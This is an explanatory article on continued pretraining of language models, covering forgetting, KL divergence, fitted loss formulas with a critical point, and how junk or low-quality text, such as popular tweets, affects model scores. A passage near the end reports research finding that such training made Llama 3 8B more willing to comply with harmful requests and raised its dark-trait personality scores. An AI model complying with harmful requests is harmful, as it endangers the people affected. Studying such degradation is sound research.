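The first model's loss on the old text equals the text's entropy of 0.500 nats, the lowest possible value. Full adaptation raises the old loss to 0.693, and the increase of 0.193 is the KL divergence from the old corpus to the new one. In the third row, the best prediction for A is the weighted average $0.2 \times 0.8 + 0.8 \times 0.5 = 0.56$. Including 20% old text removes about a third of the increase in old loss and raises the loss on new text by only 0.007 nats. The loss on new text rises so little because it is nearly flat around its minimum, whereas the loss on old text still slopes there.

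KL divergence is not symmetric. The model that fits the old text has an excess loss of 0.223 nats on the new text, while the model that fits the new text has an excess loss of 0.193 nats on the old text. The gap widens when one corpus rarely uses a token that is common in the other. If the new corpus continued with B only 1% of the time, full adaptation would raise the loss on the old text to 0.929 nats, almost all of it from cases where B comes next.

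### Penalties between real web corpora

Mansour and Heckel (2024) measured such penalties in *Measuring Fingerprints of Web-filtered Text Datasets and Fingerprint Propagation Through Training*. They trained seven small models from scratch, each on 3.2 billion tokens of a different filtered web corpus, and an eighth on the same number of tokens drawn equally from all seven. The table shows perplexities on four of the corpora. DCLM is another selection from Common Crawl.

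| Test text | Trained on FineWeb | RefinedWeb | DCLM | FineWeb-Edu | Mixture of seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb | 34.4 | 35.2 | 41.4 | 45.1 | 34.8 |
| RefinedWeb | 38.9 | 35.1 | 46.2 | 51.9 | 37.4 |
| DCLM | 53.1 | 45.4 | 32.3 | 57.2 | 33.4 |
| FineWeb-Edu | 28.9 | 29.5 | 28.9 | 23.7 | 26.4 |

The FineWeb model has a lower perplexity on FineWeb-Edu than on its own training corpus, presumably because educational prose has lower entropy. Comparing one model's loss on different texts therefore mixes entropy with divergence, and only comparing models on the same text isolates the effect of the training corpus. On FineWeb text, a model trained on RefinedWeb has a loss only 0.02 nats higher than the model trained on FineWeb. The gap is 0.19 nats for the model trained on DCLM and 0.27 for the one trained on FineWeb-Edu. Since FineWeb-Edu is a subset of FineWeb, this shows that training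 on a narrow selection of good pages from a corpus can raise loss on the corpus as a whole.

Some of this divergence reflects formatting more than knowledge or skill. The software that extracted DCLM's text often put line breaks between sentences, which raises the loss of a model trained on another corpus at many sentence boundaries. Each of these models was trained on only one corpus, so forgetting did not contribute to their losses. Their scores show roughly where a model's loss on its old data would end up if continued pretraining erased the influence of its first corpus altogether.

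### Conflict and drift

Whether a single model could do well on both corpora depends on whether the context shows which corpus the text comes from. For example, British text might continue "She turned off the" with "tap", where American text has "faucet". If nothing earlier in the passage reveals the country, the model has to divide its probability between the two words, so fitting one corpus better raises its loss on the other. The two-token example is also a conflict of this kind, in which the same context has different continuations.

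The effect is clearest in the first words of a document. Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting in Language Models*, began every training sequence with a marker that identified its corpus. They point out that with an ordinary start marker, the model would have no information about which corpus the next token should come from, so its loss on the old data would rise after training on new text even if it had forgotten nothing.

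Later in a document, the model usually has plenty of clues about which corpus the text came from. Mansour and Heckel trained a small classifier to distinguish C4 pages from FineWeb pages, and it was right 88% of the time, while two machine learning researchers managed 63%. Removing line breaks, lists and other formatting cut the classifier's accuracy to 72%, so many of the clues came from layout. The perplexities are consistent with this. The model trained on the mixture saw only a seventh as much of each corpus as the specialist did, yet its loss was within 0.11 nats of the specialist's on all seven, and within 0.04 on four of them. Most of the extra loss from training on the wrong corpus is therefore avoidable, at least when the model is trained on all of the corpora together.

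Training a model on old data and then on new data can raise its loss on the old data even when the two don't conflict. A Transformer uses most of its weights for every context, so an update that improves predictions on new text also changes predictions on old text. If no old text remains in the training data, nothing corrects these changes and they accumulate.

A short expansion shows why drift usually does harm. If training moves the weights by a small amount $\delta$, the old loss changes by about

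$$\Delta L_{\text{old}} \approx g^{\top}\delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^{\top}H\delta$$

where $g$ is the slope of the old loss at the starting weights and $H$ is its curvature. A model that has settled near a minimum of the old loss has a slope close to zero and curvature that is mostly upward. Nearly any movement then raises the old loss, and the damage grows with the square of the distance. A model that is still learning has a slope to follow, and new text that teaches general features of the language may push it downhill on the old loss as well.

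Marek and colleagues produced drift in isolation by training a tiny language model on four tasks in sequence: adding three-digit numbers, reversing digits, sorting them, and addition modulo 1000. Each problem began with the name of its task, so the same context never had two different correct answers. Under ordinary training, accuracy on each earlier task collapsed as the model learned the next. The forgetting disappeared when they mixed in examples of the earlier tasks that the model had generated before each switch. The same weights could evidently hold all four skills, and the model had lost the earlier ones only because nothing in the new data preserved them.

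Theoretical work on much simpler networks explains when forgetting is severe. *Statistical Mechanical Analysis of Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Learning* (Asanuma, Takagi and colleagues, 2021) analyses a single-layer linear network that learns one rule and then another. Each update is proportional to the input, so a weight whose input is always zero in the second task doesn't change during that task. Weights that both tasks use move towards the second rule. Forgetting is therefore mild when the two tasks have little input in common and their rules agree. *Disentangling and mitigating the impact of task similarity for continual learning* (Hiratani, 2024) reports a compatible result for a model with hidden features. Forgetting is catastrophic when similar inputs require different outputs, but fairly mild when different inputs require similar outputs.

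*Continual Learning in the Teacher-Student Setup* (2021) gives an example of two tasks that interfere with each other. A network first learns to sort handwritten digits into odd and even, then into 0–4 and 5–9. The images and the useful features stay the same, but many digits now need a different answer. So two corpora that look alike can interfere with each other more than two that look nothing alike. However, these networks understate drift, because a linear network's weight for an input doesn't change when that input is absent, while a language model has no weights reserved for old books or program code.

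Distinguishable contexts also don't help a model that lacks the capacity to fit both distributions. Marek and colleagues trained a model with only 6 million weights on 100 billion tokens, and it could not keep a low loss on English and Spanish at once, although the two languages are easy to tell apart.

The KL divergence between a model's predictions before and after training measures drift without requiring the old corpus. *Continually Post-training Small Models via Synthetic Self-distillation* (2026) reports this divergence for an instruction-tuned model with 3 billion parameters, fine-tuned on 23 mathematics datasets of equal size. Datasets that changed the model's predictions more also caused more forgetting, with a rank correlation of 0.85 in absolute value. A second experiment used a single mathematics collection and varied the source of the answers. Answers that the model had generated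 itself shifted its predictions least and preserved its programming ability best. Both experiments involved fine-tuning, but they support the view that forgetting depends on how far the predictions move, and only indirectly on how unusual the new text looks.

### A formula for the loss during continued pretraining

The identity gives the rise in loss on the old distribution once a model has fully adapted to the new one, but not how fast the model adapts. In *Learning Dynamics in Continual Pre-Training for Large Language Models*, Wang, Tissue and colleagues (2025) fitted a formula for loss over the whole course of training. They pretrained models of 106 million to 1.7 billion parameters on FineWeb, then continued training them on Knowledge-Pile, a collection of knowledge-rich text drawn from public corpora, and tracked the loss on held-out text from both.

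They also trained two kinds of comparison model. One stayed on FineWeb throughout, and the other trained on Knowledge-Pile from the beginning, with the same learning rates as the model that switched. The loss of the model that switched started on the FineWeb model's curve and moved towards the Knowledge-Pile model's curve. Their central claim is that, with enough further training, the loss on either corpus approaches what a model trained from scratch on the new corpus would reach.

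Their formula has two components, a base curve that describes training without any change of data and a shift term that describes the departure from it:

$$L = \underbrace{L_0 + A\,(S_0+S)^{-\alpha} - C_1 a_0 - C_2 a}_{\text{base curve}} + \underbrace{B\left(1-(1+E\,S)^{-\beta}\right)}_{\text{shift term}}$$

$S_0$ is the sum of the learning rates over all steps of the original pretraining, and $S$ is the same sum for continued pretraining. This sum roughly measures how far training has moved the weights. At the peak rate of 0.0002 that Wang and colleagues used, a thousand steps add 0.2 to the sum. The other capital and Greek letters are constants that they fitted separately for each test corpus.

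The base curve comes from *Scaling Law with Learning Rate Annealing* (Tissue, Wang and Wang, 2024). $L_0$ is the loss that endless training would approach. The term $A(S_0+S)^{-\alpha}$ is the part of the loss that further training can still remove, and it shrinks more and more slowly. The remaining terms, $a_0$ and $a$, capture the extra fall in loss from annealing. They add up past reductions in the learning rate, each of which takes effect gradually over roughly the next thousand steps.

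Tissue and colleagues fitted this curve to two runs of 20,000 steps with a 594-million-parameter model. It then predicted the loss in 60,000-step runs, under learning rate schedules not used in the fit, with an average error of about 0.2%. By their coefficients, going from 20,000 to 60,000 steps at a constant learning rate lowers the loss by 0.09 nats, and annealing the rate from its peak to zero lowers it by up to 0.08. Comparisons of loss on the old distribution before and after continued pretraining should therefore use checkpoints at similar points in their schedules, or differences in annealing may obscure the effect of the data.

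The shift term starts at zero when the data change and moves towards $B$, which is positive for loss on the old corpus and negative for loss on the new one. $E$ sets how soon the change begins and $\beta$ how long it lasts. In one of the published fits, $E$ is about 99, so much of the shift occurs within 50 steps at the peak rate. Because the term depends on $S$ and not on the number of steps, a higher learning rate makes the model improve faster on new text and get worse faster on old text.

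Wang and colleagues switched corpora at several points in pretraining and subtracted the base curve from each resulting loss curve. The remaining shifts were nearly identical, so they appeared not to depend on the starting checkpoint. They were also nearly identical across three model sizes. A much larger change of data, from FineWeb to legal documents, produced a larger shift of the same form.

Liew, Suzuki and Tokui (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Vision-Language Fusion*, trained language models on FineWeb-Edu, added an image encoder, and continued training on web pages that combine text and pictures. The rise in text loss over the base curve again hardly depended on the length of pretraining. In a related test with image captions, the rise hardly changed with model size between 189 million and 3.5 billion parameters.

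Wang and colleagues count every step on new data as a full step of progress on the old. Liew and colleagues had to alter this base curve because they found that, for text loss, a token from the illustrated pages was worth 0.77 of an ordinary text token and a token from a caption 0.44. The effect on new data may also depend more on the checkpoint than an additive formula allows. *Reusing Overtrained Language Models Saturates Scaling* (2025) reports that the returns to second-stage training diminish faster the longer the first stage was, and that fitting the results requires a term that combines both stages.

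### The critical point and three outcomes for old loss

A shift that is the same for every checkpoint does not mean that every checkpoint suffers equally. While the change of data pushes the old loss up, the extra training still improves the model in general and pulls it down. At a constant learning rate the annealing terms drop out, and the change in old loss since the switch is

$$\Delta L = B\left(1-(1+ES)^{-\beta}\right) - A\left(S_0^{-\alpha} - (S_0+S)^{-\alpha}\right)$$

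As $S$ grows without limit, this approaches $B - A S_0^{-\alpha}$. The old loss can get back to its starting value in the long run only if $A S_0^{-\alpha}$ is greater than $B$, in other words if the model still had more to learn when the data changed than the shift takes away. The two are equal at

$$S_0^{*} = \left(\frac{A}{B}\right)^{1/\alpha}$$

which is the critical point. A model with more pretraining than this already predicts the old corpus better than endless training on the new corpus would allow, so no amount of further training on the new corpus alone can recover the old loss.

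For FineWeb and Knowledge-Pile, Wang and colleagues fitted $A = 0.480$, $\alpha = 0.510$ and, with no old data in the mixture, $B \approx 0.265$. These values give a critical point of $S_0^{*} \approx 3.2$, or about 16,000 steps at the peak rate (64 billion tokens). Since the exponent $1/\alpha$ is close to 2, a shift twice as large would cut the critical point to roughly a quarter of that, so the same model can be well short of the critical point for one new corpus and far past it for another.

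Wang and colleagues describe three outcomes for the old loss: a continuous rise, a rise followed by a partial return, and a rise followed by an improvement on the original value. Liew and colleagues publish every coefficient needed to calculate examples of all three. For a model of about 300 million parameters that trains on text for $m$ steps and then on illustrated web pages for $n$ steps, their formula gives a change in text loss of

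$$\Delta L = 0.182\left(1-(1+0.025\,n)^{-0.299}\right) - 89.6\left(m^{-0.630} - (m+0.765\,n)^{-0.630}\right)$$

A step here is about a million tokens. The table shows the calculated change in nats for three lengths of pretraining.

| Text steps before the switch | After 1,000 new steps | 4,000 | 20,000 | 64,000 | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | +0.06 | −0.01 | −0.15 | −0.23 | −0.30 |
| 40,000 | +0.11 | +0.13 | +0.13 | +0.12 | +0.07 |
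| 200,000 | +0.11 | +0.14 | +0.15 | +0.16 | +0.14 |

The critical point for these coefficients is about 19,000 pretraining steps, or 20 billion tokens. For the model with 4,000 steps of pretraining, text loss rises at first, returns to its starting value after about 3,600 new steps, and then keeps falling. Wang and colleagues call the time needed to return to the starting loss the turning length, and it becomes infinite at the critical point. For the model with 40,000 steps, text loss rises by 0.13 nats and then recovers only a little. For the model with 200,000 steps, it is still rising at the end of the longest run in the table, and its eventual fall is too slow and small to matter in practice.

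The early results in each row are a poor guide to the later ones. After 1,000 steps all three models look worse, but the least-trained model ends up much better. Someone who stopped at 1,000 steps would wrongly conclude that the new data were harmful to that model. The other two models recover little or nothing with further training.

A temporary rise of this kind can also occur in simpler models. Asanuma and colleagues found that their linear network could lose much of its performance on the first task early in training on the second, then regain part of it without seeing the first task again. They call this effect overshoot.

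### How far the formula can be trusted

The formula closely matches the experiments it was fitted to, explaining 99.4% of the variation in old loss and 99.9% in new loss. However, loss curves are smooth and the formula has eight or more adjustable constants, so a close fit is weaker evidence than these percentages suggest. Successful predictions of runs outside the fit are better evidence. Wang and colleagues predicted losses under new learning rate schedules. Liew and colleagues predicted text loss for later switches and longer runs, with a typical error of 0.002 nats for illustrated pages.

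The critical point is less certain because it depends on a limit that no run reaches. In the example above, the shift after 64,000 steps is 0.162 nats, and the remaining 0.020 is extrapolated from the formula. If the true limit were 10% higher than the fitted one, the critical point would come about 14% earlier. The formula's general form is also uncertain. Wang and colleagues make the shift an exponential function of the share of new data, while Liew and colleagues use a ratio, and the two fit about equally well until old data become scarce. When Liew and colleagues trained on image captions with no ordinary text, text loss rose so much that they left those runs out of the fit. The formula may therefore fail where forgetting is worst.

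Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they have no theoretical proof and that their models are smaller than those in common use. If the shift is the same size at 7 or 70 billion parameters, they expect large models to be more vulnerable on general text. Larger models start from a lower loss, so the same increase would undo more of their advantage. But they did not test this, and larger models also have more capacity to fit both corpora, which is a reason to expect them to be less vulnerable.

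Researchers without the original data can't measure a model's loss on it. Wang and colleagues therefore used C4 pages from RedPajama as a substitute when they trained Meta's Llama 3.2 1B on legal documents. They treated the unknown amount of pretraining as one more constant to fit, and the formula then predicted the later part of the run from the earlier part. This shows that the curve has the same shape on a substitute corpus, but the loss on Llama's actual pretraining data may have risen by a different amount.

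Every result here concerns loss, but most users care about how a model scores on tests. Test questions usually resemble neither corpus exactly. Wang and colleagues found that the loss on several third corpora, among them arXiv papers, books and SlimPajama, was close to a fixed weighted average of the losses on FineWeb and Knowledge-Pile. During continued pretraining, loss rose on text that behaved more like FineWeb and fell on text that behaved more like Knowledge-Pile. They warn that this relationship may not hold for every pair of corpora. Where it does, a model can improve on one test and decline on another in the same run, depending on which corpus each test resembles.

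### Well-trained and undertrained models

The formula may explain the SlimPajama results, although nobody has fitted it to them. Gemma had trained on 3 trillion tokens, nearly fifty times the critical amount for the small models that moved from FineWeb to Knowledge-Pile. More general training would probably have lowered its loss only slightly, so even a modest shift would have left it with a higher loss on its original data. TinyLlama had trained on only 105 billion tokens. With an exponent of 0.51, the part of its loss that training could still remove would be between five and six times as large as at 3 trillion tokens. Most of TinyLlama's data also stayed the same, which keeps $B$ small.

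This interpretation explains only part of Gemma's decline. In the formula, the rise in Gemma's SlimPajama loss when training restarted would have to come from the learning rate terms.

Pythia allows a closer check, because its original data included the PG19 books. Its loss on them was 0.105 nats higher after 15 billion tokens of SlimPajama and 0.119 higher after 60 billion. Nearly nine-tenths of the increase had therefore occurred in the first quarter of the tokens. This matches the quick rise and long plateau that the shift term describes, though two measurements can't establish the shape of a curve, and books are only one part of the Pile. But Pythia had seen 300 billion tokens before the switch, so it was probably past the critical point for a change this large, and a longer run on SlimPajama would not have returned its loss on the books to the original level.

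## Low-quality text compared with text that is merely different

A model that moved from encyclopaedia articles to tweets, or from tweets to articles, would get worse at predicting the kind of text it was trained on first. Calling the new text "lower quality" also implies that a model would learn less from it than from other text, or learn things that are wrong, whatever the model was trained on before. In the formula for continued pretraining, the difference between corpora sets the size of the shift, while poor quality would mostly slow the general progress that offsets it. Liew and colleagues measured something close to this when they found that image captions improved a model's text prediction less per token than ordinary text did.

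### Definitions of quality

Most developers define quality by what their filters keep. A rule or a small classifier scores each document, and developers drop those that score below a threshold. Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, ran several standard filters over a random sample of Common Crawl. Requiring at least two common English words, such as "the" or "with", left 50.4% of the tokens. A classifier that recognises English left 28.2%, and the full DCLM recipe left 2.1%. Some of these filters measure difference more than quality, since the English classifier rejects even a well-written page in Polish.

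Other definitions of quality depend on how much a reader could learn from the text. FineWeb-Edu selects pages for their educational value, so it would reject a good short story as well as spam.

People can also grade text directly. For *Do Language Models Care About Text Quality?*, van Noord, Kuzman and colleagues (2024) hired two professional linguists for each of 11 European languages to sort paragraphs into five grades, from text in the wrong language or no language to text fit to publish. Even coarse grades like these are noisy. Agreement between the two linguists, corrected for chance, ranged from 0.23 for Montenegrin to 0.65 for Serbian, where 1 is perfect agreement.

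The remaining definition uses the models themselves. Mohri and colleagues define the value of a dataset $D$ as the lowest loss that any model trained on it can reach:

$$\mathcal{L}^{\star}(D) = \min_{M,N}\ \ell\big(\mathcal{A}(D,M,N)\big)$$

Here $\mathcal{A}$ is a training procedure that produces a model with $M$ parameters after $N$ steps on $D$, and $\ell$ is that model's loss on some chosen test text. Defining quality this way is sensible for choosing training data, but it is circular as an explanation, because low-quality text then makes models worse by definition. To explain a decline, quality has to be measured without using the scores of the model that declined, which Bae and colleagues could not do for Gemma.

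The definitions don't always agree. Mohri and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Saada and colleagues, who found that selecting text with a quality classifier may raise benchmark scores without lowering the loss on text considered high-quality. Such classifiers may partly select text that resembles the benchmarks.

### Junk mixed into ordinary text

Text that fails every filter can still help a model. Mohri and colleagues took a random sample of 670 million tokens from Common Crawl, made five filtered versions of it, and trained models of various sizes from scratch on each, repeating the text as often as was useful. They measured the average loss on C4, FineWeb-Edu and a set of synthetic texts. Models with 330 million parameters or more eventually reached a lower average loss when trained on the whole sample than on any filtered version. A 15-million-parameter model did better when trained on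 most of the filtered versions than on the whole sample, and longer training seemed unlikely to change that.

The filtered versions were small (the DCLM one had only about 14 million tokens), so the experiment partly compared repeating good text with training on more varied text. Filtering still helps at today's compute budgets. They estimate that training on a full 240-trillion-token crawl would start to outperform training on its RefinedWeb-style subset only at about $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations, some 2,000 times as many as in the largest pretraining run they cite.

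They then added two kinds of junk to the sample, random letter strings and web documents with the words shuffled. Both raised the loss at low training budgets, but the gaps closed as the models grew. The 330-million-parameter model even benefited from shuffled documents once it had trained on about 11 billion tokens, except in the most extreme mixture, with eight shuffled documents for every real one. A shuffled sentence about the capital of France still contains "France" and "Paris" together, so a model can learn something from it.

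They explain the tolerance with a simple linear network that learns several tasks whose inputs do not overlap. Its lowest possible error is

$$\sum_{j=r+1}^{\rho}\sigma_j^2 + \text{noise}$$

where $r$ is the number of independent patterns the network can store, $\rho$ is the number it needs, and $\sigma_j$ measures the importance of the $j$-th pattern. If $r$ is at least $\rho$, the sum is empty and the junk tasks cost nothing. A smaller network has to leave patterns out, and some of them may belong to the useful tasks.

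Random strings are easy to recognise as junk, so a model can learn to predict them without changing its predictions elsewhere. Mohri and colleagues expect harm from text that looks ordinary but is wrong, such as many pages stating that the capital of France is Copenhagen, because the same context then has conflicting continuations. They looked for such text in Common Crawl by matching keywords from MMLU questions and having a language model judge the pages. In astronomy, an average of 2.03 pages per question supported the correct answer and 0.14 contradicted it. This kind of false text appears to be fairly rare, at least on these subjects.

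All of these models trained on a mix of junk and ordinary text from the start. In continued pretraining, the new text usually replaces the old, so a model may train only on junk for the whole run.

### Continued pretraining on tweets

In *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"*, Xing, Hong and colleagues (2025) trained four instruction-tuned models further on posts from Twitter (now X). The models were Meta's Llama 3 8B and three of Alibaba's Qwen models, with 0.5, 4 and 7 billion parameters. Each model made three passes over about 1.2 million tokens. Because next-token training on tweets makes a model less likely to answer requests, the researchers then instruction-tuned each model again on 5,000 examples from Alpaca, a public set of instructions and answers.

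*LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"!* defined junk in two ways. The first was based on engagement. Junk posts were shorter than 30 tokens and had more than 500 likes, reposts, replies and quotes, while control posts were longer than 100 tokens and had drawn no response. The second was semantic. GPT-4o-mini classed conspiracy theories, clickbait and boasts about luxurious lifestyles as junk, and accurate, thoughtful or educational posts as high-quality. Junk and control sets had equal numbers of tokens. The version submitted to the ICLR 2026 conference reports that three graduate students checked a sample of the semantic labels and agreed with 76% of them. They judged roughly three in ten of the posts labeled junk to be high-quality.

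The next table shows percentage scores for Llama 3 8B as the share of junk rises. The reference model saw no tweets but had the same instruction tuning. "ARC" is ARC-Challenge with the model asked to reason step by step. In "Words", a task from the long-context test RULER, the model finds the most common words in a long list.

| Test and type of junk | Reference | 0% junk | 20% | 50% | 80% | 100% |
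|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC, engagement | 77.2 | 72.1 | 71.2 | 69.3 | 64.1 | 57.2 |
| ARC, semantic | 77.2 | 76.6 | 77.6 | 77.3 | 77.6 | 67.7 |
| Words, engagement | 91.8 | 83.7 | 83.3 | 61.8 | 62.7 | 52.3 |
| Words, semantic | 91.8 | 96.8 | 96.0 | 97.3 | 94.7 | 68.2 |

These figures come from the October 2026 revision. The conference version gave 74.9 and 84.4 for the engagement control, which then included posts with up to 500 responses. It also described ARC as a set of visual grid puzzles, but the scores are for a different test of the same name, which consists of school science questions. The revision also corrects the date of the posts, which are from 2021 to 2023 rather than 2010.

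Engagement junk generally did more damage as its share rose, although the word-finding score was slightly higher at 80% junk than at 50%. Semantic junk did no damage that these tests could detect until it made up the entire corpus. Even with only 20% high-quality posts in the mixture, both scores stayed at or above the reference. This result fits the evidence from pretraining that models tolerate junk when it is mixed with better text.

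Llama 3 8B was the most sensitive of the four models. The table below gives each model's ARC-Challenge scores with reasoning, and the change from pure control text to pure junk.

| Model | Reference | Engagement: control → junk | Semantic: control → junk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 77.2 | 72.1 → 57.2 | 76.6 → 67.7 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 88.1 | 88.4 → 83.5 | 88.6 → 86.0 |
| Qwen3 4B | 89.9 | 90.3 → 86.4 | 90.4 → 89.7 |
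| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 43.3 | 38.1 → 31.4 | 41.3 → 41.0 |

Engagement junk lowered every model's score by 3.9 to 14.9 points relative to its control. The gap for semantic junk was 8.9 points for Llama and 2.6 for the larger Qwen2.5. For the other two models it was under a point, which is within the noise of a 1,172-question test. Some individual results are erratic. On ARC-Easy without reasoning, Qwen3 4B scored 51.7% after pure engagement junk but 77.2% after 80% junk, above its control score of 75.0%.

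Xing and colleagues summarise the gaps with Hedges' g, which divides the average gap by the spread of scores between models, and report values above 0.3. The four models differ so much in ability that the spread is large, so g understates a gap that has the same sign in all of them. However, four models from two families are a small sample.

### How much of the decline was due to quality

The junk and control sets in the engagement comparison differ in at least two ways, popularity and length. At equal token counts, the junk set held more than 40,000 very short posts, and the control set held at most about 12,000 long ones. Xing and colleagues therefore varied length and popularity separately, and also trained Llama 3 8B on random tweets and on ordinary web pages from C4. AdvBench measures compliance with harmful requests, so a higher score means more risk.

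| Text used in continued pretraining | ARC-Challenge with reasoning | RULER, all tasks | AdvBench risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (reference) | 77.2 | 93.9 | 61.4 |
| C4 web pages | 66.6 | 90.3 | 75.2 |
| Long tweets with no responses | 72.1 | 89.7 | 68.0 |
| Random tweets | 66.8 | 76.4 | 83.1 |
| Short tweets | 65.2 | 73.2 | 89.8 |
| Popular tweets | 54.1 | 70.2 | 71.2 |
| Short, popular tweets | 57.2 | 71.0 | 88.8 |

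Continued pretraining on C4, a standard pretraining corpus that is not considered junk, lowered the reasoning score by 10.6 points, more than half of the 20-point loss from engagement junk. Much of the loss in reasoning therefore comes from continued pretraining itself, on almost any text unlike the data in the model's final training.

RULER scores show a different pattern. They fell by only 3.6 points after training on C4, but by 17.5 after random tweets and 20.7 after short tweets. RULER requires a model to use information from thousands of tokens back, and training on tweets gives it no practice at that. About half of the posts in the collection have 30 tokens or fewer, so even a random sample is mostly short. Brevity is a difference in form rather than quality, so a corpus of excellent short poems might do similar harm.

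The effect of popularity is harder to explain. Popular tweets lowered the reasoning score to 54.1, compared with 70.7 for tweets with no responses, a larger gap than the combined definition produced. Post length can't account for much of this gap, because length and popularity hardly correlate (0.08). Repetition can't account for much of the combined definition's gap either, because 14.1% of its control posts were exact duplicates, compared with 5.1% of the junk. The short, popular posts were angrier and more negative in tone, but popularity has almost no correlation (0.07) with the semantic quality labels. Popular posts evidently have some property that affects the model, but it isn't clear that this property should be called "quality".

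The best evidence for an effect of quality is the semantic comparison. Both sets came from the same platform and had the same number of tokens, yet Llama's reasoning score fell by 0.6 points after training on high-quality tweets and by 9.5 after training on junk tweets. The high-quality tweets also did less harm than C4, which a distribution shift alone would not explain, since tweets are presumably further from the model's pretraining data than web pages are. However, the posts labelled high-quality tended to be longer (correlation 0.46), so this comparison doesn't fully separate content from length either.

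The amount of damage also depended on the training settings. At ten times the usual learning rate, the long control tweets lowered the RULER score to 40.3, far below the 71.0 that engagement junk produced at the usual rate. At a tenth of the usual rate, the score after training on engagement junk was 87.6. In a test of a larger model, Llama 3 70B lost about 5 points on ARC-Challenge after training on engagement junk, but there was no control run, so the drop could be a general effect of continued pretraining.

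The runs shared their settings and token counts, so the text caused part of the decline. The conference version made a stronger claim, calling data quality a "causal driver" of lost ability. The revision refers more cautiously to the "social effects of data", though its definition of junk still includes length. No other group seems to have published a replication.

### Skipped reasoning and attempts at repair

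After training on engagement junk, Llama 3 8B often answered without reasoning, although the prompt asked for it. Xing and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini classify the wrong answers on ARC-Challenge. More than 70% of them contained no reasoning in every condition, and the share rose to 84% after engagement junk. In a separate count, 29.8% of the 402 failures after training on short tweets contained no reasoning, compared with 74.8% of the 501 failures after training on tweets that were both short and popular, so brevity alone did not cause the model to answer this way.

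Without step-by-step reasoning, the model trained on junk text scored 41.6 on ARC-Challenge, 4.6 points below the control model's 46.2. With reasoning, the gap was 14.9 points. The two tests score answers differently, so the gaps aren't strictly comparable, but they suggest that much of the larger gap came from a change in how the model responded, and less from lost knowledge of science.

On RULER, the junk-trained model trailed the control by 51 points before the renewed instruction tuning and by 19 afterwards, which suggests that much of the initial gap was a failure to follow instructions. On ARC-Challenge without reasoning, instruction tuning slightly widened the gap, from 5.2 points to 7.1, so some of that gap is probably a real loss of ability.

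Xing and colleagues call the decline lasting because they could not fully reverse it. When they asked the junk-trained model to criticise and revise its own answers, it made more errors. Critiques from GPT-4o-mini worked better, and after six rounds the model skipped reasoning about as often as the reference model. But GPT-4o-mini also pointed out factual and logical mistakes, so some of the improvement came from GPT-4o-mini rather than from the junk-trained model.

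More training repaired only part of the damage. Instruction tuning on 50,000 examples, which contained 4.8 times as many tokens as the junk, helped more than training on up to 2.4 million tokens of C4 or 1.2 million tokens of control tweets. The best repaired models were still 17.3 points below the reference on ARC-Challenge with reasoning, 9 points below on RULER, and 17.4 points worse on AdvBench.

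These remedies can themselves lower scores. Training on C4 reduced the reasoning score of a model that had seen no junk by 10.6 points, so it is not surprising that it failed to restore that score after junk training. Alpaca tuning may also lower scores. Llama 3 8B is listed at 53.2% on ARC-Challenge without reasoning in one set of results, while the reference model scores 47.5% after Alpaca tuning in another. If the first figure is for the model as Meta released it, the instruction tuning alone lowered the score by more than 5 points. A fairer test of lasting harm would be to give the control models the same extra training and check whether the gap between junk and control closes.

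### Safety and personality scores

Almost all the text that Xing and colleagues tried made Llama 3 8B more likely to comply with harmful requests, as other kinds of fine-tuning do. Its AdvBench risk score, graded by GPT-4o, rose from 61.4 to 88.8 after training on engagement junk, but also to 75.2 after C4 and to 83.8 after the tweets that GPT-4o-mini had selected for high quality. The reference score of 61.4 is already high for a model trained to refuse such requests, and the Alpaca tuning is a likely reason.

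The semantic labels had an inconsistent effect on safety. Qwen3 4B appeared safer after training on semantic junk, with a risk score of 26.2, than after training on high-quality tweets, with a score of 33.8. Qwen2.5 0.5B showed the reverse, scoring 79.6 after junk and 74.4 after high-quality tweets. Length had the clearest effect on Llama. Its risk score was 28.6 points higher after short tweets than after long ones, but only 6.4 points higher after popular tweets than after tweets with no responses.

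The personality results come from TRAIT, a multiple-choice test of how a model would act in everyday situations. After engagement junk, Llama 3 8B chose more answers associated with narcissism, psychopathy and Machiavellianism, and also with openness and extraversion. After semantic junk, its psychopathy score rose, but narcissism and Machiavellianism fell and agreeableness increased. Qwen3 4B's psychopathy score was 21.5 before training on either text, 2.1 after engagement junk and 0.8 after the control text, so any effect of the junk was tiny compared with the drop that followed both. The scores reflect only which answers a model selects, and they vary so much between models that they are weak evidence that junk text gives a model a darker character.

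### Human-judged quality in European languages

Van Noord and colleagues (2024) compared four web corpora and found that human judgements of quality did not predict which text was best for continued pretraining. CC100, mC4 and OSCAR come from Common Crawl, while MaCoCu was collected directly from national web domains. Linguists graded 200 paragraphs from each corpus in each language it covered.

For Albanian, Icelandic, Slovenian and Serbo-Croatian, the researchers then continued training XLM-R, a 2020 model that fills in missing words in 100 languages. In each language, they trained one model on each of the four corpora and one on all four combined, for 50,000 steps each. They then fine-tuned the 20 models and tested them on four tasks: labelling parts of speech, finding names, choosing the more likely cause or effect of an event, and judging whether a speaker is committed to a claim. The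 table gives the share of paragraphs that the linguists considered usable, averaged over seven languages, and the models' average rank, where lower is better.

| Corpus | Usable paragraphs | Average rank |
|---|---|---|
| MaCoCu | 84.2% | 2.40 |
| OSCAR | 84.1% | 3.05 |
| CC100 | 79.4% | 1.25 |
| mC4 | 63.7% | 2.80 |

OSCAR was among the cleanest of the four corpora but produced the worst models, partly because its Slovenian portion was so small that the model went through it 96 times during training. After 10,000 steps, when repetition mattered less, OSCAR was about level with MaCoCu and mC4, and CC100 was still ahead. Models further pretrained on any of the four corpora still usually outperformed the original XLM-R.

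XLM-R was originally pretrained on CC100. Van Noord and colleagues had thought this might put CC100 at a disadvantage, because it offered the model nothing new, and they don't explain why it did well. Training on familiar text may disrupt a model less, in which case similarity to the earlier data would matter more than text quality.

The study is a limited test of that idea. Its grades mostly measure whether a paragraph is running text, and don't measure whether it is true or informative. No model was trained on the worst corpus, the Maltese part of mC4, in which 164 of 200 paragraphs were in another language or no language. XLM-R also doesn't generate text. The tests measured what it gained in each language, so they could not detect forgetting elsewhere.

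### The high-quality final phase of pretraining

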